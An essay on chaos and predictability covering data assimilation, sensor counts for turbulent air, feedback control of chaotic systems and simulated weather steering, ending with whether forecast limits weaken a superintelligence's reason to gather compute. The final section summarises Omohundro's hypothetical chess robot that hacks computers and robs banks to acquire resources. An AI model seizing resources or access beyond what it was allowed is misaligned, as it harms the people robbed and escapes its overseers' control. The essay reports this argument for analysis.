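Forecasts of the weather, epidemics and teenagers' lives have gone wrong because forecasters lacked information about the present. Instruments can't be everywhere, but the parts of a system affect one another, so a computer with the right equations can calculate some of what the instruments don't measure. The number of instruments needed ranges from one, for Lorenz's three equations, to more than a million billion, for a cubic kilometre of turbulent air.

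### How one reading corrects another

Weather services run data assimilation as a cycle: new observations correct a short forecast, and the next forecast starts from the corrected state. In the earlier example, a thermometer reading of 12°C moved a forecast of 10°C up to 10.4°C. The correction is the gap between the two, multiplied by a weight that depends on their typical errors of 1°C and 2°C:

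$$\frac{1^2}{1^2+2^2}\times(12-10) = 0.4.$$

The same reading can correct the estimate of a wind that nobody measured. Suppose that in an ensemble of short forecasts, the wind is on average 2 m/s stronger for each extra degree at this place. A temperature correction of 0.4°C then implies a wind correction of 0.8 m/s. Forecasters get the link between temperature and wind from the ensemble, so extra computing lets them learn more from the same thermometer.

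Using satellite readings also requires an observation operator, the step in 4D-Var that converts the model's state into what the instrument would measure. In *Deep-Learned Observation Operators for Artificial Intelligence Weather Forecasting Models*, Lieberman, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to do this for one microwave instrument. The networks lost little accuracy when using the coarser vertical levels of AI weather models.

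Repeated readings can hold chaos in check indefinitely. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *HealDA*, put the growth of weather forecast errors at roughly a doubling each day. Suppose a reading with typical error $\sigma$ arrives every six hours. Between readings, the squared error $P$ of the estimate grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and each reading then reduces it. The two effects balance when

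$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,P} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P \approx 0.29\,\sigma^2.$$

With a perfect model, the typical error stays at about $0.54\,\sigma$, roughly half that of a single reading, for as long as the readings continue.

Lorenz's equations of 1963 show how much one instrument can reveal. Suppose it reports the first variable, $x$, exactly and continuously. A computer feeds these values into the equations for the other two variables but starts those from wrong values, with errors $e_y$ and $e_z$. With Lorenz's usual settings, the errors change at the rates

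$$\frac{de_y}{dt} = -x\,e_z - e_y, \qquad \frac{de_z}{dt} = x\,e_y - \tfrac{8}{3}e_z.$$

Multiplying each equation by its own error and adding the two makes the terms containing $x$ cancel:

$$\frac{1}{2}\frac{d}{dt}\left(e_y^2+e_z^2\right) = -e_y^2 - \tfrac{8}{3}e_z^2.$$

The right-hand side is never positive, so the combined error shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t}$. After ten units of time, less than 1/20,000 of it remains. In an ordinary forecast, a small error would have grown several thousandfold over the same period.

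Occasional readings make the problem harder. Zaki and Wang (2021), in *From limited observations to the state of turbulence*, describe a search for the starting state of the same system from 16 readings of one variable. Many starting states fitted the readings better than similar states did, so a search could easily settle on the wrong one. Giving more weight to the early readings helped. The search still found a visibly wrong state, but the path from it soon joined the true path and gave a good forecast for a while after the last reading.

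### Recovering small eddies from large ones

In turbulence, the small eddies get their energy from the large ones, so a long enough record of the large eddies might determine the small ones. Yoshida, Yamaguchi and Kaneda (2005), in *Regeneration of Small Eddies by Data Assimilation in Turbulence*, tested this with pairs of simulated flows that began with the same large eddies but different small ones. At every time step, the researchers replaced the second flow's large eddies with those of the first and computed the rest from the equations.

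The outcome depended on how small the overwritten eddies were, compared with the Kolmogorov length $\eta$, the size at which viscosity ends the cascade:

$$\eta = \left(\frac{\nu^3}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $\nu$ is the viscosity. When the overwriting covered every wavenumber up to about $0.2/\eta$, the small eddies of the second flow converged on those of the first. With less coverage, the flows moved apart. The threshold hardly changed across the Reynolds numbers that Yoshida and colleagues tried.

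A forecaster still has to observe almost the entire cascade, even though the overwritten part was less than 1% of the wave patterns in the simulations. In three dimensions, nearly all the patterns belong to the smallest sizes. The number of patterns grows with the cube of the wavenumber, so the lowest fifth of the wavenumber range contains only 0.8% of them.

Newer work supports the threshold. In *Characterizing Data Assimilation in Navier–Stokes Turbulence with Transverse Lyapunov Exponents* (2023), Inubushi, Saiki and colleagues found that the small eddies converged when the data reached $0.23/\eta$ but not when the data stopped at 0.17 or $0.20/\eta$. Other researchers had found about the same threshold with 4D-Var, so it doesn't seem to depend on the method. The threshold rose slightly, however, when Inubushi and colleagues raised the Reynolds number from 570 to 1,400. *Intrinsic relationship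 between synchronisation thresholds and Lyapunov vectors* (2024) reports that it can also change with how the flow is stirred.

Inubushi and Caulfield (2025), in *Dimensional dependence of synchronisation in turbulence*, compare the way information passes from large eddies to small ones to a game in which children whisper a message along a line. Eddies of one size mostly create eddies a little over half as large, so the information passes through many steps, and chaos distorts it along the way. Errors grow chaotically at wavenumbers below about $0.2/\eta$. Once the data cover all of those wavenumbers, viscosity damps the remaining errors.

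Two-dimensional flow needs far less data than three-dimensional flow. In Inubushi and Caulfield's simulation, observing eddies down to roughly the size at which an outside force stirred the flow was enough to recover all the smaller ones. They suggest that eddies of very different sizes interact directly in two dimensions, so information about the large eddies reaches the small ones in fewer steps. Large-scale weather resembles two-dimensional flow in some respects, which may partly explain why weather services can manage with such sparse observations, although Inubushi and Caulfield studied only one idealised flow.

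### Counting the sensors

Consider air with a viscosity of $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ m²/s and the earlier dissipation rate of 0.04 m²/s³. Its Kolmogorov length is 0.54 mm. The threshold wavenumber is then about 370 per metre, which corresponds to a wavelength of 17 mm. Capturing a wave takes at least two readings per wavelength, so the sensors must stand about 8.5 mm apart. A cubic kilometre would need

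$$\left(\frac{1000}{0.0085}\right)^3 \approx 1.6\times10^{15}$$

of them. They would have to report about 50 times a second, since the smallest eddies last about 0.02 seconds. In a shell model, *Multi-Scale Data Assimilation in Turbulent Models* (2025) likewise found that readings had to come faster than the fastest measured eddies turned over.

The count assumes perfect readings, exact equations and equally strong turbulence everywhere. It also assumes the threshold still holds at a Reynolds number tens of thousands of times higher than in the simulations. The count also covers too little air, because a 10 m/s wind would replace all the air in the cube within two minutes.

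Most of these sensors would barely extend the forecast horizon. The table combines the spacing rule with Bandak and colleagues' horizon for a 1 km eddy. They define an eddy's size as its wavelength divided by $2\pi$, so two readings per wavelength are 3.1 eddy sizes apart.

| Distance between sensors | Sensors per cubic kilometre | Finest eddies observed | Horizon for a 1 km eddy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
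| 314 m | 32 | 100 m | 780 s |
| 31 m | 32,000 | 10 m | 948 s |
| 3.1 m | 32 million | 1 m | 984 s |
| 8.5 mm | 1.6 million billion | 2.7 mm, and the rest by calculation | about 994 s |

A network of 32,000 sensors already gives 95% of the possible forecast horizon. Going from 32 million sensors to the full count multiplies their number by 50 million and adds ten seconds to the horizon.

Zaki and Wang propose a different rule for the spacing, based on the Taylor microscale, which is roughly how far the flow carries one of the smallest eddies before the eddy dies out. In their simulations of a turbulent channel, readings up to two microscales apart were enough if they were taken at least once per Lyapunov time. With wind fluctuations of 3.4 m/s, the microscale in this air would be about 26 cm, so sensors could be about half a metre apart. That would take about 7 billion sensors per cubic kilometre,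 some 200,000 times fewer.

That saving is doubtful because Zaki and Wang tested the rule at only one low Reynolds number, where the two rules give similar distances. In Yoshida and colleagues' runs, two Taylor microscales grew from 22 to 53 Kolmogorov lengths as the flow became more turbulent, while the spacing implied by their threshold stayed at about 16. Zaki and Wang also set an easier target, a 90% correlation with the true flow instead of complete convergence. Some saving is realistic, though, where the air moves past fixed sensors. *State estimation in turbulent channel flow from limited observations* (2020) found that more frequent readings could make up for wider spacing along the flow.

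### Noise, heat and data

In the finest network, a sensor has to detect eddies that move at about 5 cm/s, so errors much larger than that would hide them. Assimilation can average out some of the noise. In the channel simulations, simple interpolation between readings with 10% noise gave errors of about 30% of the average spin near the wall. Zaki and Wang report 4% for assimilation, but their graph suggests this figure is for noise-free readings.

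The sensors would also disturb the air. If each ran on a millionth of a watt, they would give off 1.6 gigawatts of heat in every cubic kilometre. The turbulence itself dissipates only about 48 megawatts in that volume (1.2 billion kg of air at 0.04 watts per kilogram). The network would therefore heat the air more than 30 times as strongly as the turbulence does, and the warmed air would rise, altering the motion being measured. Keeping the heat below 1% of the natural dissipation would limit each sensor to 0.3 billionths of a watt. With 32,000 sensors, even at one watt each, the heat would be less than 0.1% of the natural dissipation.

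Transmitting the data is a similar burden. If each sensor sends two 16-bit numbers 50 times a second, the total is about $2.6 \times 10^{18}$ bits a second. At a billionth of a joule per bit, sending them would take 2.6 gigawatts. The physical minimum is far lower. Sending a bit against thermal noise at room temperature takes at least about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, which puts the minimum total below a hundredth of a watt. So the obstacle is engineering, and a very capable engineer could greatly reduce it.

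Instruments that observe from a distance avoid most of the disturbance. But Zaki and Wang point out that experimenters who measure a whole volume at once have to choose between a large region and fine detail.

### What real observations have bought

Forecasters measure an instrument's contribution with observing-system experiments, in which they withhold one kind of data and see how much worse the forecasts get. If errors double every day and removing a data source multiplies the starting error by $r$, forecasts lose $\log_2 r$ days of lead time. A 10% increase in the starting error shortens lead time by about three hours, and a doubling shortens it by a day.

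Forecasts of some storms depend on the data much more than this average suggests. After Hurricane Sandy, Tony McNally and colleagues at ECMWF reran the forecasts with some of the satellite data left out. In forecasts made four to five days ahead without the polar-orbiting satellites, the storm stayed well offshore and then reached Maine, a day late, instead of New Jersey. The researchers then used extra computing to recalculate how uncertain the short forecasts were with fewer data. This recovered part of the lost accuracy because the system made more use of the remaining satellites.

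AI has recently made assimilation possible with much less computing. Assimilation takes about 40% of ECMWF's operational computing, according to Gupta and colleagues, and preparing the starting states for its ensemble occupies about 1,800 computer nodes for an hour. Their network, HealDA, turns about ten million readings into a global starting state in under a second on one graphics processor. However, its 500 hPa heights differ from ERA5 by about twice as much as those in ECMWF's starting state. Forecasts started from HealDA's states lost somewhat less than a day of lead time, close to what one doubling of the error should take away. This is a substantial loss, since Gupta and colleagues equate 24 hours of lead time with a decade of traditional model development. Part of it may arise because HealDA uses data from fewer kinds of instrument than the weather services do.

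Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) claim better results in *FuXiWeather2*. They trained their network on weather-station and balloon readings as well as reanalysis, so that it could correct errors in the reanalysis. By their own evaluation, it beat ECMWF's main forecast on 91% of measures and stayed useful for 9.75 days at 500 hPa. Gupta and colleagues warn that the choice of scoring method can shift such results by 12 to 24 hours, and that an earlier FuXi system's long range was partly due to blurred forecasts. Even with that uncertainty, the network's range is similar to that of forecasts that start from conventional assimilation.

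Forecasters can also send aircraft or balloons to the places where an error would grow most. Suppose equal errors in two regions grow eightfold and twofold by the time of the forecast. The total error is proportional to $\sqrt{8^2+2^2} = 8.2$. Halving the first region's error lowers this to 4.5, which extends the forecast by about 21 hours if errors double daily. Halving the second region's error instead lowers it only to 8.1, which extends the forecast by about 50 minutes.

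Lorenz and Kerry Emanuel studied this strategy in 1998 with a 40-variable model, and forecasters have since tried it in the field. *Forecast-Ensemble-Based Active Binary-Threshold Query Design for Interval Data Assimilation* (2026) cites a 2016 review that found targeting can help, but the benefit depends heavily on the case, the instruments, the model and the scoring method. One reason could be that the estimate isn't necessarily wrong in a sensitive region. Vonich and Hakim describe earlier attempts to find the changes to the starting state that would most improve a two-day forecast. Those changes often made the first 12 hours worse.

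AI models make it easier to find sensitive regions, because a computer can work backwards through a neural network. Beucler and colleagues explain that doing this with a physics-based model takes a second program, which is expensive to build and maintain. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) applies the backward calculation to individual observations in a model trained on observations.

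Researchers also want to use AI models to plan new satellites. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) tested whether four of these models, when given perfect values of temperature, wind or pressure during a 60-day run, would correct their other variables too. Some did, consistent with a 1969 prediction, but a graph-based model performed poorly and in one setting became unstable. AI models do not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so planners should be careful with such tests, which could make a sparse observing network look better than it would be in the real atmosphere.

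### When a sensor is worth more than a processor

More sensors bring diminishing returns, just as more computing does. With $n$ independent readings, the measurement error is proportional to $n^{-1/2}$, so removing one decimal digit from it takes a hundred times as many readings. Compute $C$ reduces the error of a second-order grid at the same rate. If measurement accounts for a share $s$ of the total error, small increases in both extend the forecast by about

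$$\Delta T \approx \frac{1}{2\lambda}\left(s\,\frac{\Delta n}{n} + (1-s)\,\frac{\Delta C}{C}\right).$$

If errors double daily and $s = 0.9$, 10% more readings add about an hour and a half of foresight, while 10% more computing adds ten minutes. Prices also matter, since a tenth of the world's weather satellites doesn't cost the same as a tenth of a supercomputer.

Sensors are the better purchase when the equations are good, errors grow fast and important parts of the system, such as tropical winds, go unobserved. Where observations are sparse, assimilation relies on the model, which builds the model's errors into the starting state. Direct readings remove these errors as well as those caused by the missing observations.

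More computing power helps more than new instruments when existing readings go unused. Xu and colleagues used only 38 of the 8,461 channels that one infrared satellite instrument measures, partly to avoid redundant data and partly because processing them all would have taken too much computing. Computing power also helps more when the model is at fault, which researchers can check by starting one weather model from another's estimate of the present. According to Vonich and Hakim, such experiments generally show that errors that vary from case to case come from the starting state and that recurring errors come from the model. More measurements would not correct a recurring model error, such as always predicting too much rain.

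In some cases neither more sensors nor more computing power helps much. A forecaster with 32,000 sensors in a cubic kilometre of turbulent air is within a minute of the limit on how far ahead the air's motion can be predicted, however powerful the computer.

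## Steering a chaotic system without predicting it far ahead

Better sensors and faster computers can't extend a forecast past its intrinsic limit, but someone who can push the system may not need to forecast that far. Feedback control means repeatedly measuring a system and pushing it towards a desired state. Chaos helps because a small push, like a small error, soon has a large effect.

The mathematician John von Neumann, who started one of the first projects to forecast weather by computer, hoped to control the atmosphere in this way. The physicist Freeman Dyson heard him speak at Princeton around 1950 and described the talk in *Infinite in All Directions* (1988). Dyson recalled him saying, "All processes that are stable we shall predict ..." Von Neumann imagined aeroplanes releasing smoke wherever an instability was about to begin. Dyson thought he was mistaken, because a small push to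 a chaotic motion generally leads only to another chaotic motion.

That is true of a single push. But two years after Dyson's book, *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed that a series of small, well-chosen pushes can make a chaotic system repeat itself.

### Holding a system on an unstable orbit

A chaotic system typically has infinitely many periodic orbits, patterns of motion that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. These orbits are unstable, so the slightest deviation grows and the system wanders off. In the method of Ott and colleagues, the controller finds some of these orbits and chooses the most useful one, then measures how fast deviations from it grow and how the orbit shifts when an adjustable setting changes. The controller then waits until the system comes close to the orbit and changes the setting slightly at each pass to cancel the deviation.

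The model fish pond, with its rule $4r(1-r)$, shows the arithmetic. A pond that is exactly three quarters full stays that way, since $4 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.75$, but any small deviation doubles each week and changes sign. Suppose that the manager can change the growth factor from 4 to $4+p$, perhaps by adjusting the feed. If this week's deviation is $e$, next week's is about

$$e_{\text{next}} \approx -2e + 0.1875\,p.$$

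Choosing $p = 10.7\,e$ makes this zero. If the population is 0.753, the manager raises the factor to 4.032, which makes the next value 0.7499 instead of 0.7440. The following week's correction is only about −0.0009.

If the manager can change the factor by at most 1%, the method works only when the population is within 0.00375 of the target. Without intervention, the population is that close in about one week out of 180, so the average wait is about three and a half years. If the manager can change the factor by up to 10%, the average wait is 18 weeks.

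Ott and colleagues tested the waiting time on the Hénon map, a chaotic rule with two variables, using 128 random starting points for each maximum push size. The average wait followed their predicted power law fairly well. For their settings, the formula implies that cutting the maximum push to a tenth makes the average wait about 15 times as long.

The method still works with random noise if the noise is always too small to push the system out of the range where the method applies. When Ott and colleagues added noise with occasional large kicks, the system stayed near its target most of the time but now and then escaped, and they had to wait for it to return. Escapes were rarer when the noise was weaker.

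A controller can estimate the orbits and growth rates from a record of past measurements, so the method doesn't require the system's equations. Later in 1990, experimenters used it to hold a vibrating magnetic ribbon on either of two orbits and switch between them at will. Small pushes can't switch a machine with a single stable cycle in this way, because they change the cycle only slightly. Ott and colleagues therefore suggested that engineers might build chaos into systems that have to do several jobs.

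### Aiming at a distant state

Waiting for the system to come close wastes time. A controller can instead use chaos to get there sooner, which researchers call targeting. A push of size $u$ changes the state a time $t$ later by about $u e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. Moving the system a distance $D$ away from its original path therefore takes about

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{D}{u}.$$

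This is the formula for the forecast horizon, with the push in place of the initial error. In the Lorenz equations, the effect of a push a thousand times smaller takes only 7.6 time units longer to grow to the same size. In the fish pond, the effects of a 1% change in the growth factor spread over the whole range of populations within about eight weeks. A manager who knows the pond well can therefore reach the target in about two months instead of three and a half years.

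Targeting does require a forecast, and any error in the manager's estimate of the population grows as fast as the effect of the push. With a single push, the final miss as a share of the distance moved equals the initial error divided by the size of the push. To land within 1% of that distance, the manager has to know the starting population to within 1% of the size of the push. A butterfly's flap may change next month's weather, but nobody could choose the change without knowing the motion of the rest of the air to within a small fraction of the flap's own effect on it. Further pushes along the way make this requirement less strict, because they correct errors while they are still small.

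The best-known example of targeting is ISEE-3, a spacecraft NASA launched in 1978 to study the solar wind from a point between the Earth and the Sun. In 1982, mission planners began using its leftover fuel to send it towards a comet. Its path under the combined pull of the Earth, Moon and Sun was so sensitive that small engine burns could line up five passes by the Moon, the last about 120 km above the surface. That last pass sent it out of the Earth–Moon system, and in September 1985 it became the first spacecraft to visit a comet when it flew through the tail of Giacobini–Zinner.

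Although the motion was sensitive, the planners could calculate it months ahead because they tracked the craft accurately and errors grew little between corrections. They did not use the 1990 method, which did not yet exist and would have needed changes anyway. According to *Controlling Hamiltonian chaos*, the original version does not apply directly to frictionless systems such as orbiting bodies, because deviations can rotate around an orbit as well as grow. The paper extends the method to such systems.

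### The information a controller needs

A controller can't correct a deviation without learning its direction. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd worked out how much a measurement can help. They express uncertainty about the state as an entropy $H$ in bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions that someone would have to ask to pin the state down. If a controller gathers $I$ bits about the state, the amount by which it can reduce this entropy obeys

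$$\Delta H_{\text{with feedback}} \leq \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I,$$

where $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is the best that it could do without looking. Each bit gathered removes at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

When the fish population is near equilibrium, the pond's manager loses one bit of information about it each week. If the manager knows only that the population lies in some narrow range, that range will be twice as wide a week later, and adjustments made without new information can't prevent this. Learning which half of the range the population is in takes one bit and halves the range again. The manager therefore needs one bit a week to keep the uncertainty constant, and slightly more to shrink it.

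The data-rate theorem extends this reasoning to systems with many variables. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, among others, proved versions of it for linear systems. Nair, Evans and colleagues (2003), in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, extended it to nonlinear ones. Near the state that a controller wants to hold, small deviations in some directions multiply by factors $\eta_1, \eta_2, \dots$ at each time step. Under fairly mild conditions, a controller can make the deviations die away exponentially if, and only if, it receives information at a rate

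$$R > \sum_{|\eta_i| \geq 1} \log_2 |\eta_i| \quad \text{bits per step}.$$

Only the unstable directions count, because deviations in the other directions shrink by themselves.

*Lyapunov Exponent Spectrum Software* (Sprott, 2005) gives Lyapunov exponents of 0.906, 0 and −14.57 for the Lorenz equations. Only the first is positive, so following a typical chaotic path takes information at the entropy rate, about 1.3 bits per unit of time. In a forecast made from a single measurement, an error grows by a factor of $e^{27.2}$, or about $6 \times 10^{11}$, over 30 time units, so the measurement has to be correct to about 12 digits at the start. That is about 39 bits, the same amount that feedback at 1.3 bits per unit of time uses over the whole period.

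So feedback doesn't reduce the total information needed, but it lets a controller gather that information a little at a time. Forecasting 300 time units ahead would require measuring the starting state to 118 digits, which no instrument could do. But a controller could follow the system for 300 units using an instrument that never reads more than two or three digits.

The rate also depends on what the controller is trying to do. The heated fluid in Lorenz's equations can, in principle, lie still or circulate steadily in either direction, though all three states are unstable at his usual settings. Their local growth rates give very different costs:

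| Aim in the Lorenz equations | Minimum rate, in bits per time unit |
| --- | --- |
| Keep the system within its usual range of behaviour | 0 |
| Hold a steady circulation | 0.27 |
| Follow a typical chaotic path | 1.3 |
| Keep the fluid still | 17 |

The zero in the table fits a general result that Kawan (2020) proves in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*. For a class of chaotic systems, a controller needs no information to keep the system on an attractor, the set of states it approaches by itself. The system stays within bounds without help, even though chaos makes the details unpredictable.

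Guaranteeing accuracy takes more data. Kawan, Matveev and Pogromsky (2020), in *Remote state estimation problem*, ask how much data an observer needs to keep its error in proportion to the initial error, whatever path the system takes. The required rate depends on the most unstable path rather than the average one. For the Lorenz equations, it is at least 17 bits per time unit if the observer has to cover states arbitrarily close to the still fluid.

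These figures are minimums for an exact model without noise, and Nair and colleagues say they do not propose their scheme as a practical controller. But an ordinary data link carries millions of bits a second, so in a small system a slow response or a weak push is likely to cause trouble long before a lack of bits does.

### Pinball, and what can replace prediction

Delay matters because a deviation keeps growing while the controller is measuring, calculating and moving. Suppose that a deviation $e$ grows at the rate $\lambda e$ and the controller can push back at a rate of at most $U$. Once $e$ is larger than $U/\lambda$, even the strongest push cannot stop it. If the instruments miss deviations smaller than $\varepsilon_0$, and the controller responds after a delay $\tau$, then it keeps control only if $\varepsilon_0 e^{\lambda\tau} < U/\lambda$. Rearranging gives

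$$\tau < \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{U/\lambda}{\varepsilon_0}.$$

This is the horizon formula with $U/\lambda$ as the tolerance. To hold a system in place, a controller has to predict it only as far ahead as the controller's own delay.

This point is central to a dispute about pinball. Heninger calculated that nobody could predict a ball bouncing between three disks for more than 12 bounces. He concluded that chaos limits the skill of any player, however intelligent, because a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. He acknowledged that experts do much better than beginners. They catch the ball with the flippers, send it up ramps that return it to them, and avoid the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic.

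The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that this last observation refutes the conclusion. Heninger had shown that a ball is unpredictable on a table with no player, but that does not determine how many points a player can score. The argument would have been the same if the limit had been 120 bounces instead of 12. Gwern said experts can keep a ball in play until they are too tired to continue. He also argued that fast control, good prediction and strong intervention can substitute for one another. One of his examples was fusion reactors, where fast control systems confine a plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. Another was a pendulum that balances upside down if its pivot vibrates fast enough, even though nothing measures or predicts its motion.

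The inequality for $\tau$ supports Gwern's claim about substitution, but force, precision and response speed are not equally good substitutes. Doubling the force or halving the measurement error lets the controller respond only one doubling time of the deviation later. If the delay is ten doubling times too long, the controller needs about a thousand times the force or precision, so responding faster is usually better where it is possible.

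Heninger's table is controllable if the player can adjust the ball's path during play. A ball that bounces straight back and forth between two disks is on an unstable periodic orbit. If the disks are 5 cm apart and 2 cm in radius, deviations from this orbit grow nearly sevenfold at each bounce. (Heninger's factor of five is a lower bound that leaves out existing errors in direction.) If a camera could detect deviations as small as 0.1 mm and a magnet under the table corrected the path after every bounce, the remaining error would grow to about 0.7 mm by the next bounce, when the magnet would correct it again. This could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely, using less than three bits of new information per bounce.

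Heninger is right that skill is limited for a player who launches the ball and then only watches, and for any goal that depends on where an untouched ball will be after 20 bounces. But he extended that limit to skill in general, and it doesn't hold when the player can intervene again or reach the goal by another route, both of which most real games of pinball allow.

### Steering the weather in simulations

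In *Controlling the Global Weather* (2002), the meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed a modern version of von Neumann's plan. A control system would repeatedly measure the atmosphere, calculate small changes that would lead to better weather, and make them. Hoffman and colleagues tried the calculation on a simulation of Hurricane Iniki, which hit the Hawaiian island of Kauai in 1992. Using a form of the assimilation method 4D-Var, they found a small change to the starting state that made the simulated storm miss the island. Most of the temperature changes were only tenths of a degree.

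However, they covered a large area. Warming the lowest kilometre of air over a square 100 km on a side by a tenth of a degree takes about $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ joules, which is what a large power station produces in two weeks. No existing device could deliver that heat in the right pattern within a few hours.

Twenty years later, Miyoshi and Sun tested a complete feedback loop on Lorenz's three equations in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (2022). The solutions trace a shape with two wings, one for each direction of circulation, and jump between them irregularly. The researchers treated one run as the real weather. According to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022), they made tiny changes to that run whenever any of three forecasts showed a coming jump. This kept the system on the same wing at least 80% of the time. The forecasts only had to give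 enough warning for a small push to work.

In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) extended the method to a model with more variables. They could observe only some of the variables, and those imperfectly, but small pushes designed in advance still prevented extreme events. They examined how success over simulated centuries depended on the length of the forecasts, the size and location of the pushes, and the quality of the observations.

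These experiments all took place in computer models, and the Lorenz systems are far simpler than the atmosphere. In *Chaos theory provides hints for controlling the weather*, RIKEN, the Japanese institute behind the work, says only that sudden downpours could potentially be modified this way. ThatsMaths judges that we are far from being able to deflect hurricanes or avert heatwaves.

AI weather models could let researchers find useful pushes with much less computing, because a computer can work backwards through them. Vonich and Hakim did almost exactly this in their hindsight experiments, though to find better starting states rather than ways to change the weather. Their changes to the starting state improved GraphCast's forecasts far more than Pangu-Weather's, so a push that works in one AI model may do much less in another, or in the real atmosphere. The models also predict the effects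 of very small pushes poorly, because they don't reproduce the butterfly effect in the strict sense.

In the real atmosphere, the main tool so far is cloud seeding, in which aircraft or ground stations release particles that help cloud droplets or ice form. Miyoshi and Sun say it has had only limited success, with unclear implications for severe weather, mainly because it works only in air that already holds more moisture than it can keep as vapour.

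### Where control breaks down

As cloud seeding shows, knowing the right push is useless to a controller who can't make it. The jet stream has no equivalent of the fish pond's single setting, which affects the whole population. A controller may also lack access for legal or practical reasons, like a pinball player who isn't allowed to open the machine.

The push also has to stand out from everything the controller has not measured. In turbulence, a disturbance to the smallest eddies eventually affects the large ones, but so do all the other small eddies. Unless the controller knows those as well, the effect of the push on the large eddies is no more predictable than the rest of the noise. To steer a 1 km eddy, it makes more sense to push on something nearly as large and to repeat the push every few minutes, though this gives up much of the amplification that makes chaos attractive to a controller.

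Each additional unstable direction requires more measurement and more control. The manager of ten separate fish ponds loses ten bits of information about them each week, and has to adjust ten growth factors or find an arrangement in which one setting affects several ponds differently. *Controlling Chaotic Dynamic-Systems*, by Romeiras, Grebogi and colleagues, extended the 1990 method to systems with more variables, so controlling them is possible in principle. But recovering every eddy in a cubic kilometre of air would take more than a million billion sensors, and suppressing them would also require devices to push them.

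A rival may also try to steer the system. If one party nudges a chaotic system towards an outcome that a rival dislikes, and the rival notices three doubling times later, the rival has to push eight times as hard to cancel the effect. Acting early is therefore an advantage. But the rival has fresher information, and the first party has to keep measuring and responding to defend its gains. The rival can also choose some moves at random so that the first party can't plan around them. Financial markets work somewhat like this, with many traders reacting to one another's trades.

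Finally, a successful push has unintended effects. A hurricane steered away from one coast may hit another. Beyond the forecast horizon, nobody can say what the weather would have been without the push, so neither the controller nor the victims can prove what it caused in a particular case. Detecting an effect statistically takes many cases. If cloud seeding raises average rainfall by 10%, and the standard deviation of natural rainfall between storms equals its average, a trial would need about 1,600 seeded and 1,600 unseeded storms to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

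### When short forecasts are enough

The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen studied a more general version of the controller's problem in *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It* (2021). Their decision-maker adapts to a changing environment, but every adjustment is costly. They found that short-range predictability can be much more valuable than long-range predictability, even when adjustments are very costly, the decision-maker cares a lot about the future, and the long run is very uncertain. This is because the decision-maker can revise earlier decisions as conditions change.

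A simple case shows why the cost of adjustment matters. Suppose that a firm wants its capacity $x_t$ to match demand $\theta_t$, and that its loss in each period is

$$(x_t - \theta_t)^2 + a(x_t - x_{t-1})^2,$$

where $a$ is the cost of changing capacity. Without discounting, the firm's best choice gives a forecast of demand $j$ periods ahead a weight proportional to $k^j$, where $k$ is the number below 1 that satisfies $k + 1/k = 2 + 1/a$. If $a = 1$, then $k$ is 0.38, and a forecast five periods ahead counts for less than 1% as much as current demand. If $a = 100$, then $k$ is 0.90, and the same forecast counts for about 60% as much. Even then, the firm will have a better forecast for that period by the time it arrives, and can still make part of the adjustment later.

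As adjustments become more expensive, a firm has to rely more on its initial forecast. A city can't move a dam when the rivers change, so it needs a forecast for the dam's whole lifetime. The manager of a fish pond, who adjusts the feed every week, needs to forecast only one week ahead.

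## Does a limited forecast horizon weaken a superintelligence's reason to gather computing power?

An agent that can keep adjusting its actions often has little use for very long forecasts or the computing power they require. Many writers on AI nevertheless expect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to gather as much computing power as it can. Whether chaos undermines that expectation depends on how much of the computing power would go into forecasts and what else the same resources could be used for.

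### Where forecasts come into the case for compute

The expectation goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently, unless someone explicitly counteracts the tendency. One of his examples, which he develops in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from his company Self-Aware Systems, is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot needs compute to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it will try to get more of both, even by breaking into computers and robbing banks. It will also try to get them early, so that it can use them for longer and stop others from getting them first.

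The same reasoning applies to any goal that takes physical or computational resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the general idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) as instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions one exception, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

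Forecasts matter here because Omohundro's agents consider the consequences of their actions before they choose. But even in the original example, much of the compute goes to a task that chaos doesn't limit. The chess robot knows the rules and the position exactly, so it has no error in its initial conditions that could grow. It needs more compute to search further ahead because each extra move multiplies the number of possible games. Some of its money also buys information, from books and tutors, rather than compute.

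### The argument from chaos

Written out in steps, the argument against gathering compute is as follows:

1. An agent with almost any goal does better with better plans.
2. Better plans need forecasts that reach further ahead.
3. The systems that matter most to such plans, such as weather, markets and people, are chaotic.
4. Extra compute extends forecasts of a chaotic system slowly, and in some systems hardly at all.
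5. So beyond some point, extra compute adds little to what an agent can achieve.
6. So a superintelligence has little reason to gather more compute than that.

Guinn's *Limits of the Technological Singularity* contains most of these steps. Guinn equates intelligence with the ability to predict the future, anticipate how possible actions would change it, and choose well among them. Besides the squaring map, the paper includes a simulation of three bodies moving under gravity. The forecast lasted 1,865 seconds when the initial error was one angstrom, and 10,394 seconds, 5.6 times as long, when it was near the Planck length. Guinn concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning.

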